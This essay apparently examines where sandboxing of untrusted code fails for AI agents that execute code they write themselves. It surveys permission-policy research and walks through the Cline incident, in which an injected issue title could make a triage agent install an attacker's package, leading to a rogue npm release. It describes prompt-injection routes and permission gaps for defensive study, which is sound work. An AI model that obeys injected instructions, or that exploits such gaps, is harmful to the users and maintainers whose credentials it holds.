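# Where the untrusted-code analogy breaks for agents executing self-written code

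## What isolating untrusted code has assumed

Untrusted code is code that someone runs without grounds to rely on its author or its behaviour. People run such code constantly, mostly without noticing. A browser executes scripts from the pages it opens, and the build servers of open-source projects execute test code submitted by strangers. The standard protection is a sandbox, an environment that limits which files, system functions and network addresses a program can reach. If the program is hostile or broken, the damage should stay inside the sandbox.

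AI agents have added a new source of code. An agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools in a loop, and one of those tools often runs programs. The model writes a script or a shell command, the computer executes it seconds later, and the model writes the next one. The usual advice is to treat this self-written code like any other untrusted code and run it in a sandbox. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes et al., 2025) describes an increasingly prominent line of work that also treats the model itself as untrusted and restricts it with isolation and outside checks. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu et al., 2026) organises its survey of agent safety around the places where isolation can fail.

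The advice draws on about fifty years of experience with other people's programs. How far it applies to agents depends on the assumptions behind that experience.

### One turn of an agent's loop

Suppose a user asks an agent why a report shows too few sales for the northern region in March. The software around the model sends it the request and descriptions of the available tools. The model replies with a tool call, say to read a spreadsheet. The software reads the file and adds its contents to the context, which is the text the model works from. Next the model writes a twenty-line script that totals the sales by region, and another tool runs it. The software adds the script's output to the context, or the error message if the model got a column name wrong. The model then writes another script, perhaps to look for duplicate order numbers. This continues until the model produces an answer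 instead of another tool call.

The script that looks for duplicates did not exist when the script that totals the sales began to run, and the user could not have listed either beforehand. Even if the sandbox contains the totalling script perfectly, the script's printed output leaves the sandbox by design and enters the model's context, which the model uses to write more code.

The spreadsheet is also in the context. If one of its cells contains a sentence addressed to the agent, the model may act on it as if the user had typed it. This is an example of prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in material an agent reads and the model follows it as an instruction. The attacker never touches the sandbox and doesn't need to write any code.

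### Confinement, least privilege and the confused deputy

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, gave an early and clear account of what can go wrong when one program (the customer) runs another that may be untrustworthy (the service). Methods already existed to keep the service away from any data the customer had not explicitly given it, but two harms remained. The service may not perform as advertised. Lampson saw no general technical remedy for this short of certifying the program, though the wrong outputs at least leave the customer with evidence. The service may also leak the customer's data to the service's owner, and the customer will generally see no sign of it. Preventing this leak is the confinement problem.

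Lampson listed several ways a service can leak data. It can keep the data until its owner calls it, write the data to a file the owner can read, or send a message to one of the owner's processes. It can also encode a few bits in the amount on its bill, since the owner must receive a copy. It can even vary its load on the machine, so that another program running at the same time can read the signal from the slowdown. Lampson called the bill a legitimate channel and the slowdown a covert one, because nobody built the latter to carry information.

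The simplest cure, a rule that the confined program may call no other program at all, would work but is quite impractical. Lampson's alternative has several parts:

- The confined program must be memoryless, so that it keeps nothing from one call to the next.
- Any program it calls must be either trusted or confined in turn.
- The customer must determine what goes into the legitimate and covert channels, and the supervisor (the core of the operating system) must enforce this for the covert ones.

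Lampson conceded that enforcement might cost a lot, and that a customer might prefer to limit the leakage and accept what remains.

The adversary in this setup is the service's owner, who chose the program in advance and tries to receive the data from outside. The customer is on the other side of the boundary, and everyone knows which program is which.

Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) sets out a general model of protection in which each protected object has a wall around it, with a guard at a door in the wall. The guard corresponds to a reference monitor, the component that checks every requested action against a policy before it happens. The paper's simplest example is hardware between the processor and the memory that compares every address a program uses with two numbers, a base (the lowest address open to the program) and a bound (how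 far past the base the program may go). Only the supervisor can load new numbers, because only the supervisor runs with a privileged bit switched on. The check works without any information about who wrote the program or what it is for.

Saltzer and Schroeder also offered eight design principles, which they regarded as warnings more than absolute rules. The best known is least privilege, which means that every program and user should have only the access the job requires. This limits the damage from accidents as well as attacks. Fail-safe defaults means that a program has no access until someone grants it. Complete mediation means that the guard checks every access, and they drew two consequences from it that matter for agents. The system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, and designers should be suspicious of any scheme that remembers the result of an earlier check,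 because the authority may have changed since then. Economy of mechanism means keeping the design small and simple, because protection flaws do not show up in normal use and people have to find them by reading the software line by line. The other four are open design, separation of privilege (two keys instead of one), sharing as little mechanism as possible between users, and making protection easy enough that people apply it correctly.

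They acknowledged one difficulty, which they called the dynamics of use. A system that expresses a fixed set of permissions is fairly easy to design. The task is much harder when permissions change while programs run, and harder still when the programs themselves request the changes. To find out whether a user called O'Hara could ever read file X, one must check whether O'Hara has access now, whether O'Hara can change the list of who has access, whether O'Hara can change who may change that list, and so on.

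Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a failure that an access check did not prevent. The time-sharing company Tymshare kept a compiler in a system directory and gave it permission to write there so that it could record statistics about its own use. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system found that the compiler had permission to write there and allowed the request, so the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

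The compiler had authority from both its own licence and the user who invoked it, and it could not indicate which one it was using for a given request. A confused deputy is a program with legitimate rights that is induced to use them for someone who lacks them. Hardy points out that the code for writing debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong, without being changed, when the operators later added the licence. Hardy's preferred repair was the capability, an unforgeable token that both designates a file and authorises its use. With capabilities, the user would have needed to supply a token for the billing file, which they would not have had.

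### Applets, web scripts, build jobs, macros and notebooks

Java applets were small programs that a web page could deliver to the visitor's machine. Race (2025), in *So Long and Thanks for All the Applets*, recalls that an applet could originally access nothing on the local system without the user's permission, and could open network connections only to the host it came from. A component called the Security Manager enforced these limits. According to OpenJDK's *JEP 411* (2021), a formal proposal for changing Java, the Security Manager at first treated local classes as trusted and remote applets as untrusted. Later, signed applets could gain the same access as local code. Java 1.2 then made all code untrusted by default and let users grant specific permissions to specific bodies of code.

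That finer scheme failed. A developer who wanted only to restrict which files an application could read had to work out and grant every other permission it needed. Anyone who used a library had to give the library's permissions to their own code too, unless the library's author had taken special care. It was easiest to grant everything. Mullan and Buckley report in *JEP 486* that more than 1,000 methods in the Java libraries had to check permissions and more than 1,200 had to raise their own, all for a feature that very few applications switched on. In their experience, most of those applications would "blindly grant all permissions to their code". Java's maintainers deprecated the Security Manager in 2021, permanently disabled it in JDK 24, and removed the applet interface in JDK 26. Mullan and Buckley still recommend sandboxing, but from outside, using containers, hypervisors (which run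 whole virtual machines), or the operating system's own restrictions.

Browsers had meanwhile settled on a different rule for scripts, the same-origin policy. MDN's *Same-origin policy* says it restricts how a script loaded from one origin, roughly one site address, can interact with resources from another. web.dev's *Same-origin policy* explains that people keep many sites open at once, and without the restriction a single compromised script could expose everything in the browser. Browsers apply the policy based on which site a script belongs to, regardless of whether that site is honest.

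Continuous integration (CI) servers automatically build and test each proposed change to a software project. On GitHub, anyone can copy a public project into a fork, edit it, and propose the edits as a pull request. That person then controls the code being tested, and even the file that sets what the server runs. GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* explains how the platform limits the risk. The job gets a token that can only read the project and none of the project's other secrets, so although hostile code may well run, there is little for it to steal. Approval rules also limit how freely outsiders can use computing time.

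Office macros are small programs inside documents, and criminals have long used them to deliver malware. Microsoft's announcement of a change in how Office handles macros explains that Windows attaches an attribute called the Mark of the Web to files from untrusted locations such as the internet. Office uses this record of origin to decide whether a file's macros can run. Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office* describes how the application blocks macros in a marked file and tells the user that its source is untrusted.

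A Jupyter notebook stores text, code and the code's saved results in one document. Jupyter doesn't try to limit what the code can do, because running arbitrary code is the point of the product. It only tries to prevent code from executing just because a user has opened someone else's notebook. Whether it trusts saved output depends on whether the current user produced it. When a user runs and saves a notebook, the server computes a signature from the contents and a secret key, and stores it in a database that only this user can write to. The next time the notebook is opened, saved HTML and JavaScript can display and run only if the signature matches. Otherwise, Jupyter strips or ignores them. Once the user decides to run the code, Jupyter treats it as trusted and lets it do anything.

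### Six assumptions

These arrangements look quite different, but much the same beliefs about the program are behind them:

1. The program is fixed before it runs.
2. Whoever runs it knows its origin.
3. Its trust level, set at launch, stays valid.
4. There is little enough code for people to review.
5. It can do its job with little access.
6. What it leaves behind does not later run with greater rights.

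No precedent relied equally on all six, and every one of the six was already somewhat false before anyone built an agent.

Assumption 1 has been weak on the web for decades, because a page can fetch more JavaScript each time it loads and whenever the visitor clicks something. Christodorescu and colleagues list the safeguards that browsers have accumulated against this dynamic code loading. A Content Security Policy specifies which outside scripts a page may load. Sandboxed frames isolate third-party content from the rest of the page. Subresource Integrity detects whether a script has changed since the site's developer approved it, which in effect restores assumption 1 for that file. These safeguards work fairly well because a website has an owner who decides what to include and from which address. They compensate for a weak assumption 1 by relying more on assumption 2.

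Assumption 2 also has weaknesses. W3C's *Same Origin Policy* notes that a page's script element can execute content from foreign origins, and such a script acts with the rights of the page that included it. The browser makes no use of the script's own origin. The Mark of the Web is weaker still, because users can remove it, and Microsoft's warning links to an article that explains how. A signature establishes at best who produced a program, not that the program is safe.

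The Tymshare compiler violated assumption 3 because its rights changed while everyone kept treating it as the same harmless program. A more recent example is GitHub's pull_request_target trigger. Jobs started by this trigger hold the project's secrets and a more powerful token, which is safe while they run only the project's own code. Some developers wanted to test outside contributions with access to resources such as a private package registry, so they set up these jobs to fetch and run the contributor's code. The job's trust level is appropriate at launch, but not once it runs that code. This mistake has caused several supply-chain compromises, even though the documentation already described the safe pattern. In June 2026 GitHub (2026) changed its standard checkout tool to refuse the common forms of the mistake by default. It also introduced a default policy, to be enforced from December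 2, 2026, that blocks the trigger in public repositories with no applicable policy of their own.

Assumption 4 needs the most care because several of the precedents never depended on it. Browsers run a web page's scripts without anyone reviewing them first. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted the protection mechanism to be small enough to inspect line by line, but they didn't ask this of the programs it confines. Review matters when code moves from the untrusted side to the trusted side, as when a maintainer merges a stranger's pull request, or when an analyst checks whether a phone app needs the permissions it requests. A system that never promotes code in this way can do without assumption 4.

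As for assumption 5, an applet that draws a chart needs only a rectangle on the screen, and most tests of a pull request need no passwords. Lampson's cautious customer grants a service access only to the items it needs as input or output. Problems arose when the code needed more access. The developers who misused pull_request_target mostly had a reasonable aim, to run a test that needed a credential, and the Java developers who granted every permission just wanted their applications to run. Least privilege seems to have worked best where the code needed little privilege.

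Lampson stated a version of assumption 6 in his rule that a confined program must be memoryless. Modern systems do keep data between runs, so they limit what a run can leave behind and how later runs use it. By default, GitHub gives pull_request_target jobs read-only access to the default branch's cache, so that a compromised job cannot plant something there for an unrelated job to pick up. It also tells developers that a more privileged workflow should treat files it collects from other workflows as untrusted data. Jupyter's signatures protect whoever opens a notebook, since its saved output comes from an earlier run and can contain live JavaScript.

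### Four ways agent-written code differs

The code that an agent writes and runs during a task differs from code in the older settings in four ways. It has no fixed author, an attacker may influence it at any step, there is a lot of it, and it often needs wide access to be useful.

Christodorescu and colleagues contrast agents with phone apps. An app has a developer, a more or less fixed set of tasks, and code that someone can analyse before installing it. With an agent, "there is no app developer and there is no app", only a request in ordinary language that can change as the conversation goes on. The script in the sales example came out of the model's training, the user's wording and whatever the agent had read up to then. Neither the user nor the company that trained the model wrote it. A signature would show which agent produced the script, but not which of these influences mattered.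 Human programmers also paste code from strangers, but they can usually say where it came from. Christodorescu and colleagues find that, for an agent, the source of an instruction is hard to assess.

Any file, web page or error message that enters an agent's context can affect the next program it writes, which gives attackers a way to influence that program. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) traces many old vulnerabilities to computers that keep code and data in the same memory, and argues that language models blur the distinction further because text now drives the planning. An agent cannot ignore all the instructions in the material it reads. It has to follow a tool's documentation to use the tool, and when a bug report refers to a second report, a good agent reads that one too. Christodorescu and colleagues compare following such instructions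 to dynamic code loading. On their account, a harmful injection differs from a useful adjustment in where the text came from and how much it changes the task. They add that agents lack the two things that made dynamic loading manageable on the web, namely reliable information about the source and a sandbox for what has been loaded.

Training can make models better at resisting injected text, but they still fail at some rate. Hardware that compares a memory address with a base and a bound has no such failure rate. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a hypothetical guard that correctly refuses 99% of unauthorised requests, and observe that an attacker can exploit the other 1%. If attempts were independent, an attacker with 100 tries would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from failures could do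 better.

An agent can produce a lot of code because its loop allows it to write a new program at every turn. These programs range from one-line commands to hundreds of lines, and many have served their purpose before a person could have finished reading them. A human team also writes more code than any one person reads, but it rarely runs each draft within seconds of writing it and feeds the output straight into the next.

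The interests of the user and the security engineer conflict most visibly over access. An agent repairing a failed software release may need the source code, the package registry, a test database and credentials for the server, and it may not be clear which of these it needs until it is halfway through. More access generally leads to better work, but it conflicts with least privilege. Christodorescu and colleagues treat this conflict as arising anew with each task, since the right permissions depend on what the user has asked for. Zhang and colleagues add that an agent's plan changes as new facts come in, so an access policy written by hand in advance quickly becomes inadequate. Saltzer and Schroeder had already called changes to authorization a severe complication in 1975, when the programs requesting them at least stayed the same from one request to the next.

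## A GitLab comment task: why permissions cannot be fixed in advance

Assumption 1 was that a program is fixed before it runs, so someone can work out its permissions beforehand. Christodorescu and colleagues use an example to show how this assumption fails for agents. A developer has logged in to GitLab, a site where software teams keep code and discuss each bug or request in a numbered "issue". The developer tells a browser agent to comment on issue 745 that the work is done. A browser agent uses websites as a person would, looking at the page and clicking, scrolling and typing. It works inside the developer's browser session, so without further limits it can do anything the developer can do on GitLab and on every other site where the developer has logged in.

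The least-privilege policy for this request has three parts. The agent may open issue 745, it may write in the comment box, and it may touch nothing else in GitLab or the browser session. The developer then asks for a summary of issue 745. Christodorescu and colleagues don't write out the second policy, but the same reasoning gives something like this:

| Access | Request to comment | Request to summarise |
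|---|---|---|
| Open and read issue 745 | yes | yes |
| Write in its comment box | yes | no |
| Read other issues that 745 depends on | no | perhaps |
| Anything else in GitLab or the session | no | no |

The agent should lose permission to comment between the two requests. If it keeps that permission, an instruction hidden in the issue could lead it to post under the developer's name during a task that requires no posting. *Lingering Authority* (2026) describes the same problem within a single coding task. An agent changes a timeout in one file and later has to update a second file to match. It should have access to the second file only during that step. An ordinary sandbox leaves the file accessible for the whole run.

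The "perhaps" entry in the table is harder to settle in advance. The agent must read issue 745 to find out whether it depends on another issue, and by then the agent's context contains text that strangers may have written. One option is to erase the context and predict a new policy from the new request alone. Christodorescu and colleagues consider this secure but point out that the agent loses what it has learned. They leave open how to change the policy safely while the untrusted text is still in the context.

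Human-written code can be over-privileged too, as when a script that posts one comment uses a token for the whole account. But someone can read that script, see which requests it makes, and restrict the token to those requests. A closer precedent is a person typing commands into an interactive interpreter, where the program is also written line by line. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a later paper from the same group, notes that such sessions typically fall back on the operating system's permissions, and that agents inherit this gap. The person in such a session chooses each line, whereas an agent's next line may depend on what someone wrote in issue 745.

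### Who could write the policy

Android's developers define a list of permissions, an app's developer picks from it, and the user sees the choice when installing the app. Christodorescu and colleagues' claim that an agent has no such developer is too strong if taken literally. That role might belong to the company that wrote the software around the model and chose its tools, or to the user who wrote the request.

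The company knows the tools but not the task, so it can only declare the permissions that tasks in general might need. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) tested fixed policies of this kind on 20 file and email tasks. The agent completed none of them under a policy that blocked every change to data, because every task required writing something. It completed 12.2 on average under a policy that allowed everything except deletion, but that policy failed to stop it from acting on a planted email with instructions to forward messages about security vulnerabilities.

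An employer can do somewhat better by setting permissions for each department. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested this on synthetic requests from six departments of an invented company. Department limits removed 27.9% of the available access, weighted by how dangerous each permission was. Adding a classifier that predicted the permissions needed for each request raised this to 84.4%. That figure slightly overstates the classifier's benefit because it includes permissions removed by mistake.

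The user knows the task but seldom states its limits. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (2026) tested Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on infrastructure and prompt-injection tasks. Of 143 actions outside the authorised scope, 132 broke rules that were not in the user's request or any tool output. When the experimenters stated the rules and reran the tasks, none of the three agents proposed an out-of-scope action.

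So users could help a great deal by writing the rules down, but it's doubtful that most will. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people without a software background. One group set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something. They set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", which postpones the decision until the agent acts. This group then blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action individually.

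A weaker version of the claim therefore seems right. There are people who could write a policy for an agent, but before the agent starts, none of them knows both what the tools can do and what the task will require.

### Clicks, system calls and web requests

Even someone who knew exactly what the agent should be allowed to do on GitLab would still need to express it as a rule that a computer can check. A rule about clicks would not work, because the same point on the screen may open an issue on one page and delete it on another. *ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes a related failure, in which an agent that was forbidden to navigate directly to a site reached it by searching on DuckDuckGo and clicking the result.

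Rules about system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, have a similar weakness. If the agent posts its comment by running a script it has written, an ordinary sandbox can check that the script connects only to GitLab, but deleting a project would use the same connection. Wang and Zheng (2026) argue in *Sandlock* that useful network rules for agents often have to cover the method and path of a web request as well as the address. For encrypted traffic, their sandbox can apply such rules only if the program inside accepts the sandbox's own certificate.

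Wang and Zheng also describe a job whose permissions should change partway through. Installing a project's packages requires network access and permission to write to the package folder, but the tests that follow should have neither. Sandlock lets the software around the agent detect when the test program is starting and cut off the network from then on. Wang and Zheng warn against relying on command names for containment, since hostile code can rename a tool or reimplement it. Containment has to come from the restrictions that the kernel then enforces.

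Plain language has the opposite problem. "Do not share sensitive data" expresses what the user wants, but a reference monitor has no fixed test for "sensitive". *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that the meaning of such words depends on context and that formal policy languages cannot express it. Security researchers use the term "semantic gap" for the mismatch between the level at which people state rules and the level at which computers can enforce them.

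Meng and colleagues enforce the policy on web requests. A change to the user's data normally reaches the server as a request with a method, an address and some content, however the agent navigates GitLab. In their system, ceLLMate, the website's developers publish an agent sitemap, which gives each security-relevant request a name such as "view cart" or "place order". The developers or another trusted party also write policies that allow named actions, sometimes under a condition such as a spending limit. A model selects the policies a task needs, the user confirms them, and a browser extension checks every request. This restores much of the Android arrangement, with the website doing the job of the phone's operating system.

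Meng and colleagues tested the extension on two GitLab tasks. One was commenting "we are working on it" on an issue, which is very close to the original example, and the other was upvoting an issue. The model selected permission to read and write issues. The researchers then ran 12 scripts in place of the agent to simulate an attacker with full control of it. The scripts tried to delete projects, steal access tokens and add the attacker's login keys, among other things, and the extension blocked all 12.

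This is good evidence that the enforcement works, but every attack in the test needed an action outside the policy. ceLLMate does not check what a permitted comment contains, so it would not stop the agent from posting something harmful on the issue. Permission to write issues also appears broader than permission to comment on issue 745. The system handles only single requests so far, so it does not cover the change from commenting to summarising.

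Three models performed the selection step on a separate set of 209 shopping, travel and software tasks, and picked exactly the right policies for 94% to 100% of the tasks in each category. They were less reliable when they also had to fill in values such as a spending limit, getting both the policies and the values right on 81% to 97% of 32 shopping tasks. In one error, a model allowed additions to the shopping cart when the user had asked for a wishlist. Meng and colleagues had rewritten the tasks to be realistic and specific, so the models would presumably do worse on vaguer requests. The system is meant to refuse access when a request is too vague.

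They also required the policies to form a partial order, so that whenever several cover the same actions, one is the narrowest. Existing permission systems don't always have this property. According to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026), the permission tables that Microsoft publishes for Graph, its interface to Office data, give no unique least-privilege answer for 29.8% to 33.3% of tasks, compared with 3.2% for Google's tables. The possible answers always authorise different operations, so a person or model has to choose between them on other grounds.

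### Letting a model write the policy

A menu of policies requires every website to cooperate. The more general proposal is for a model to write a new policy for each request and for ordinary software to enforce it. Tsai and Bagdasarian's system, Conseca, writes the policy before the agent begins. A separate model call receives the request, the tool documentation and some trusted context, such as file names and known email addresses, but not the contents of emails or files. For each command, the model writes whether the agent may use it, what its arguments must look like, and why. When Alice asks the agent to answer urgent work emails, the policy forbids deletion and lets the agent send mail only from Alice, only to work addresses and only with "urgent" in the subject.

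With these policies the agent completed 12.0 of the 20 tasks on average, compared with 14.0 with no policy. Conseca denied the planted forwarding request in every task except the one that told the agent to carry out requests in urgent emails. These results come from an early prototype tested on hand-made tasks. Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge that the approach is fundamentally limited because a policy writer shielded from untrusted text cannot predict actions that depend on it. If the user tells the agent to do whatever the manager's email requests, the necessary permissions depend on the email's contents.

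*Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) allows the policy to change during the run. A model writes the first policy from the request and may propose a new one after a tool returns a result. A logic solver then checks whether the new policy allows any tool call that the old one refused. If it doesn't, the change takes effect automatically. Otherwise, the change needs approval from a person or a preset rule. In the GitLab example, dropping the comment permission would pass automatically, but adding access to a linked issue would need approval. Injected text may fool the model into proposing a wider policy, but it cannot make that policy take effect without approval.

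Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks with planted instructions. With GPT-4o as both agent and policy writer, Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%. On a second benchmark, ASB, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. In these tests, they approved every expansion automatically to simulate a careless user. The first policy alone cut the AgentDojo share to 2.5%, and only 6% of later updates were expansions.

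*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* objects that all such schemes make the reference monitor probabilistic. Nobody has a formal specification of which actions the model should allow and when, so nobody can prove it will write the right policy.

The strength of the objection depends on the design. When a model judges each action as it comes up, an attacker can keep trying to mislead it. The attacker loses that opportunity if a model writes the policy from trusted text and ordinary software enforces it, and a person can inspect the policy before the run. The policy may still be wrong, and *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) acknowledges that a monitor will permit an unsafe action if the policy does. The paper proposes checking that every requirement in the original text has a matching rule and that every rule has a basis in the text.

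*Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) separates errors in enforcing policies from errors in choosing them. When the correct policies were supplied, attackers who adapted to the defence succeeded in none of the four groups of tasks. When a model selected the policies, they succeeded in about 10% of the banking scenarios and in none of the other three groups. The enforcement was the same both times, so the breaches came from the choice of policy.

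### How accurate the policies are

Some errors are easy to miss because the policy looks valid. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) had a model translate written rules into a policy language in a single step. The model mistranslated 62.5% of the rules that should forbid something, often because its output contained no active prohibition. It also omitted the ownership condition from 60% of the rules that depended on one, so the policy gave access to people who should not have had it.

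Predicting permissions from a request is also error-prone. On 100 test requests in Noyan's study, Claude Haiku 4.5 granted unnecessary permissions in 42% of cases and withheld necessary ones in 11%. A much smaller model trained for the task had rates of 23% and 21%. Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system should withhold necessary permissions in fewer than 10% of cases and have a precision of at least 0.90. No tested setting met both criteria.

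Progent's low attack rates need not contradict this, because an attack rate covers only what the agent tried. If the agent ignores an injected instruction, the attack rate doesn't show whether the policy would have allowed the resulting action. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents defences with actions directly. It uses AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks to build 10,471 tests, each checking whether a defence would allow a particular tool call at a particular point. It weights unnecessary calls from 1, for a reversible read of the user's own data, to 27, for an irreversible action that affects money or other people. Leakage is the total weight of the unnecessary calls a defence allows, divided by the total weight of all the unnecessary calls presented to it.

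The table gives results with Claude Sonnet 5 making the decisions. AC4A, introduced in *AC4A* (2026), sets permissions on resources such as a calendar instead of on tool calls. Permission Assistant and Claude Code's auto mode have a model judge each call. Sharma and colleagues also tested CaMeL, which has a model write a whole program before the agent reads untrusted data.

| Defence or baseline | Leakage | Necessary calls allowed | Tasks completed, without → with defence |
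|---|---|---|---|
| Permission Assistant | 8.1% | 96.1% | 85.6% → 74.2% |
| Progent | 10.3% | 90.2% | 87.6% → 87.6% |
| AC4A | 11.1% | 71.5% | 85.6% → 50.5% |
| Claude Code auto mode | 30.1% | not measured | 92.4% → 89.0% |
| Allowing the right tools with any arguments | 35.5% | 100% | not applicable |
| Policy written from the known solution | 0.2% | 91% | not applicable |

The differences among the top three rows are too small to rank them, but all three leak far more than the policy written from the known solution. Leakage is a strict measure because it counts harmless extra calls, such as checking a balance. The benchmark's checks confirm only 27% of the labels, and the other labels follow from Sharma and colleagues' rules for constructing the tests. Updating the policy during the run clearly helped. When Sharma and colleagues froze Progent's first policy, its leakage rose from 10.3%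 to 16.1%, while the share of necessary calls it allowed barely changed.

One of the banking tasks shows why a better model might not be enough. The user asks the agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment, and the notice implies a new amount of 1,200. AC4A writes its policy from the request and the tool descriptions, so it cannot see that figure. With Sonnet 5, it allowed the change to 1,200 but also changes to 0 and 0.01. With the weaker Haiku 4.5, it refused all three, including the correct one. A policy writer could read the notice to find the amount, but the notice is one of the places where the benchmark plants attacks.

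Permission Assistant allowed 1,200 and refused the wrong amounts, although it too had only the request and the proposed call. Presumably it refused amounts that did not look like rent, which would not help against a wrong but plausible figure. When Sharma and colleagues repeated the tests with identical input, any two of Permission Assistant's runs agreed on only about 92% to 93% of the calls. AC4A's leakage ranged from 9.6% to 13.6% over three identical runs, so a user who makes the same request twice may get two different sets of permissions.

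## The Cline incident: a stranger's text acting with a maintainer's rights

In the GitLab example, an instruction hidden in an issue might have led an agent to post under the developer's name. Something worse probably happened at Cline, an open-source coding assistant with more than five million installs. On December 21, 2025, Cline's developers added an agent to their public GitHub repository to triage new issues by reading each one, working out what it was about and posting a first reply. On February 17, 2026, an unknown person published an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program.

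### From an issue title to a package release

*Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) reports that Cline ran an agent using Claude Opus 4.5 in a CI job that anyone with a GitHub account could start by opening an issue. The job inserted the issue's title directly into the agent's prompt, among the developers' own instructions. The agent had tools to edit files, fetch web pages and run shell commands.

Khan found that an attacker could write an issue title that made installing a software package look like a required step before triage. Package installers run setup scripts automatically, so the attacker's code would run without the model reading it. Khan tested this on a copy of the repository, and the agent complied every time.

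According to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), the triage job's GitHub token could only read the repository and write to issues. But the job shared a cache with the one that published Cline's nightly builds, so code planted by the triage job could run in the nightly job, which held the publishing credentials.

Those credentials could publish production releases as well as nightly builds. The two marketplaces for Cline's editor extensions tie a token to the publisher, not to one extension. On npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, Cline used the same package for nightly and production releases. Cline told Khan that its production releases needed a maintainer's approval, but anyone with the nightly token could publish without it.

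Khan reported the flaw on January 1, followed up three times without a substantive answer, and went public on February 9. Cline removed the triage job within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials. The next day an anonymous person emailed Khan, claiming to hold Cline credentials that still worked. Khan passed this on, and Cline replied that it had replaced everything, but it had deleted the wrong npm token. The npm page Cline used to check its work showed no active tokens, although the exposed one still worked.

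At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on February 17, someone used that token to publish version 2.3.0. The only change was a setup script that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source project. Cline released a clean version at 11:23 a.m. and then revoked the right token. The Hacker News' *Cline CLI 2.3.0 supply chain attack* (2026) reports that version 2.3.0 did not affect the editor extensions.

The triage agent's injection flaw is well established, and the thief probably got in through it. Khan found signs of a tampered cache in nightly jobs that failed between January 31 and February 3, and considers the agent the most obvious way in, but doesn't claim to have proved it. Cline's post-mortem describes the same route as one an attacker could have taken.

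### The check on who submitted the code

GitHub withholds secrets from pull requests that come from forks, and describes this rule as protection against malicious users (GitHub, 2021). The rule depends on assumption 2, since it sets a job's access by where the code came from.

An issue contains no code, so this rule didn't apply. GitHub ran the triage job from a file that Cline's own developers had put on the default branch, so under the rule everything in the job counted as the project's own code. But the agent wrote the shell commands that mattered after the job had started, and after reading an issue title in which a stranger could specify what to install.

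Cline's agent was a confused deputy much like Hardy's compiler, except that it could receive a package name through a field meant for a title, while the compiler received the billing file's name through an option meant for file names.

The software that ran Claude in the CI job had a setting that controlled which users without write access could start it. Cline allowed everyone, presumably because outsiders file many of the bug reports. A stricter setting would have blocked the attack as Khan described it, but not a close variant. If only maintainers could start the agent and one of them asked it to look at a stranger's issue, the maintainer would pass the check and the stranger's title would still enter the prompt. To block this variant, the check would have to cover who wrote the text the agent has read as well as who started the job.

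David C describes such a rule in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The rule, suggested in a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. Cline's agent would then have had roughly the rights of a GitHub user with no role in the project, who can read the public code and comment on an issue. GitHub already restricts code in pull requests this way, and the suggestion extends the restriction to text. Khan similarly advised Cline to limit the agent to reading files and using the GitHub commands that triage needs. The restriction would have done little to hinder triage.

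### What signatures and commit authors record

Better records of provenance would not have exposed the problem. Git, which stores a project's history, records an author for every change, but the agent's commands never became part of that history. The file that defined the triage job was correctly attributed to someone at Cline, but this did not help reveal the problem.

The package's address could also mislead. In Khan's demonstration, it named Cline's own repository, but the code could sit in someone else's fork, because GitHub lets people reach a fork's commits through the original project's address. *GitHub Actions is the weakest link* (2026) calls commits reached this way "imposter commits" and notes that the security company Chainguard documented them in 2022. The paper proposes that GitHub's own loader check that a commit belongs to a branch of the named repository, rather than only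 to one of its forks.

If the agent had signed every command, all the signatures would have been valid, because the agent did issue the commands. A useful record would show which passages in the context led to each command, but nobody can yet extract that reliably from a model. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains that, for now, the only safe assumption is that a model's output derives from all of its inputs. If an agent has read forty files by forty people, each command it then writes must be labeled with all forty people as sources. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, describes the same difficulty for investigators. After injected text has led an agent to send data out, the log contains only a successful call that the agent had permission to make.

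A December 2024 attack on Ultralytics, a popular AI library, shows the uses and limits of provenance. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) describes two rounds of malicious releases. The first came with valid attestations, which are signed statements of where and how a package was built. The statements were true, because the project's own build job had produced the malware. They helped investigators rule out a stolen publishing token and look for the fault in the source code or the build. For the second round, the attacker used an old token that the project had never revoked. Those releases could be recognized as illegitimate because they had no attestations.

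The Hacker News reports that Cline has since moved its npm publishing to OpenID Connect, which replaces a stored token with a short-lived credential for a particular job. With no stored npm token to steal, the February 17 release could not have happened in the same way. But if injected code runs inside the publishing job, the job will publish the tampered package with valid credentials, as happened with Ultralytics.

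### Claude Code: the same session after one hostile file

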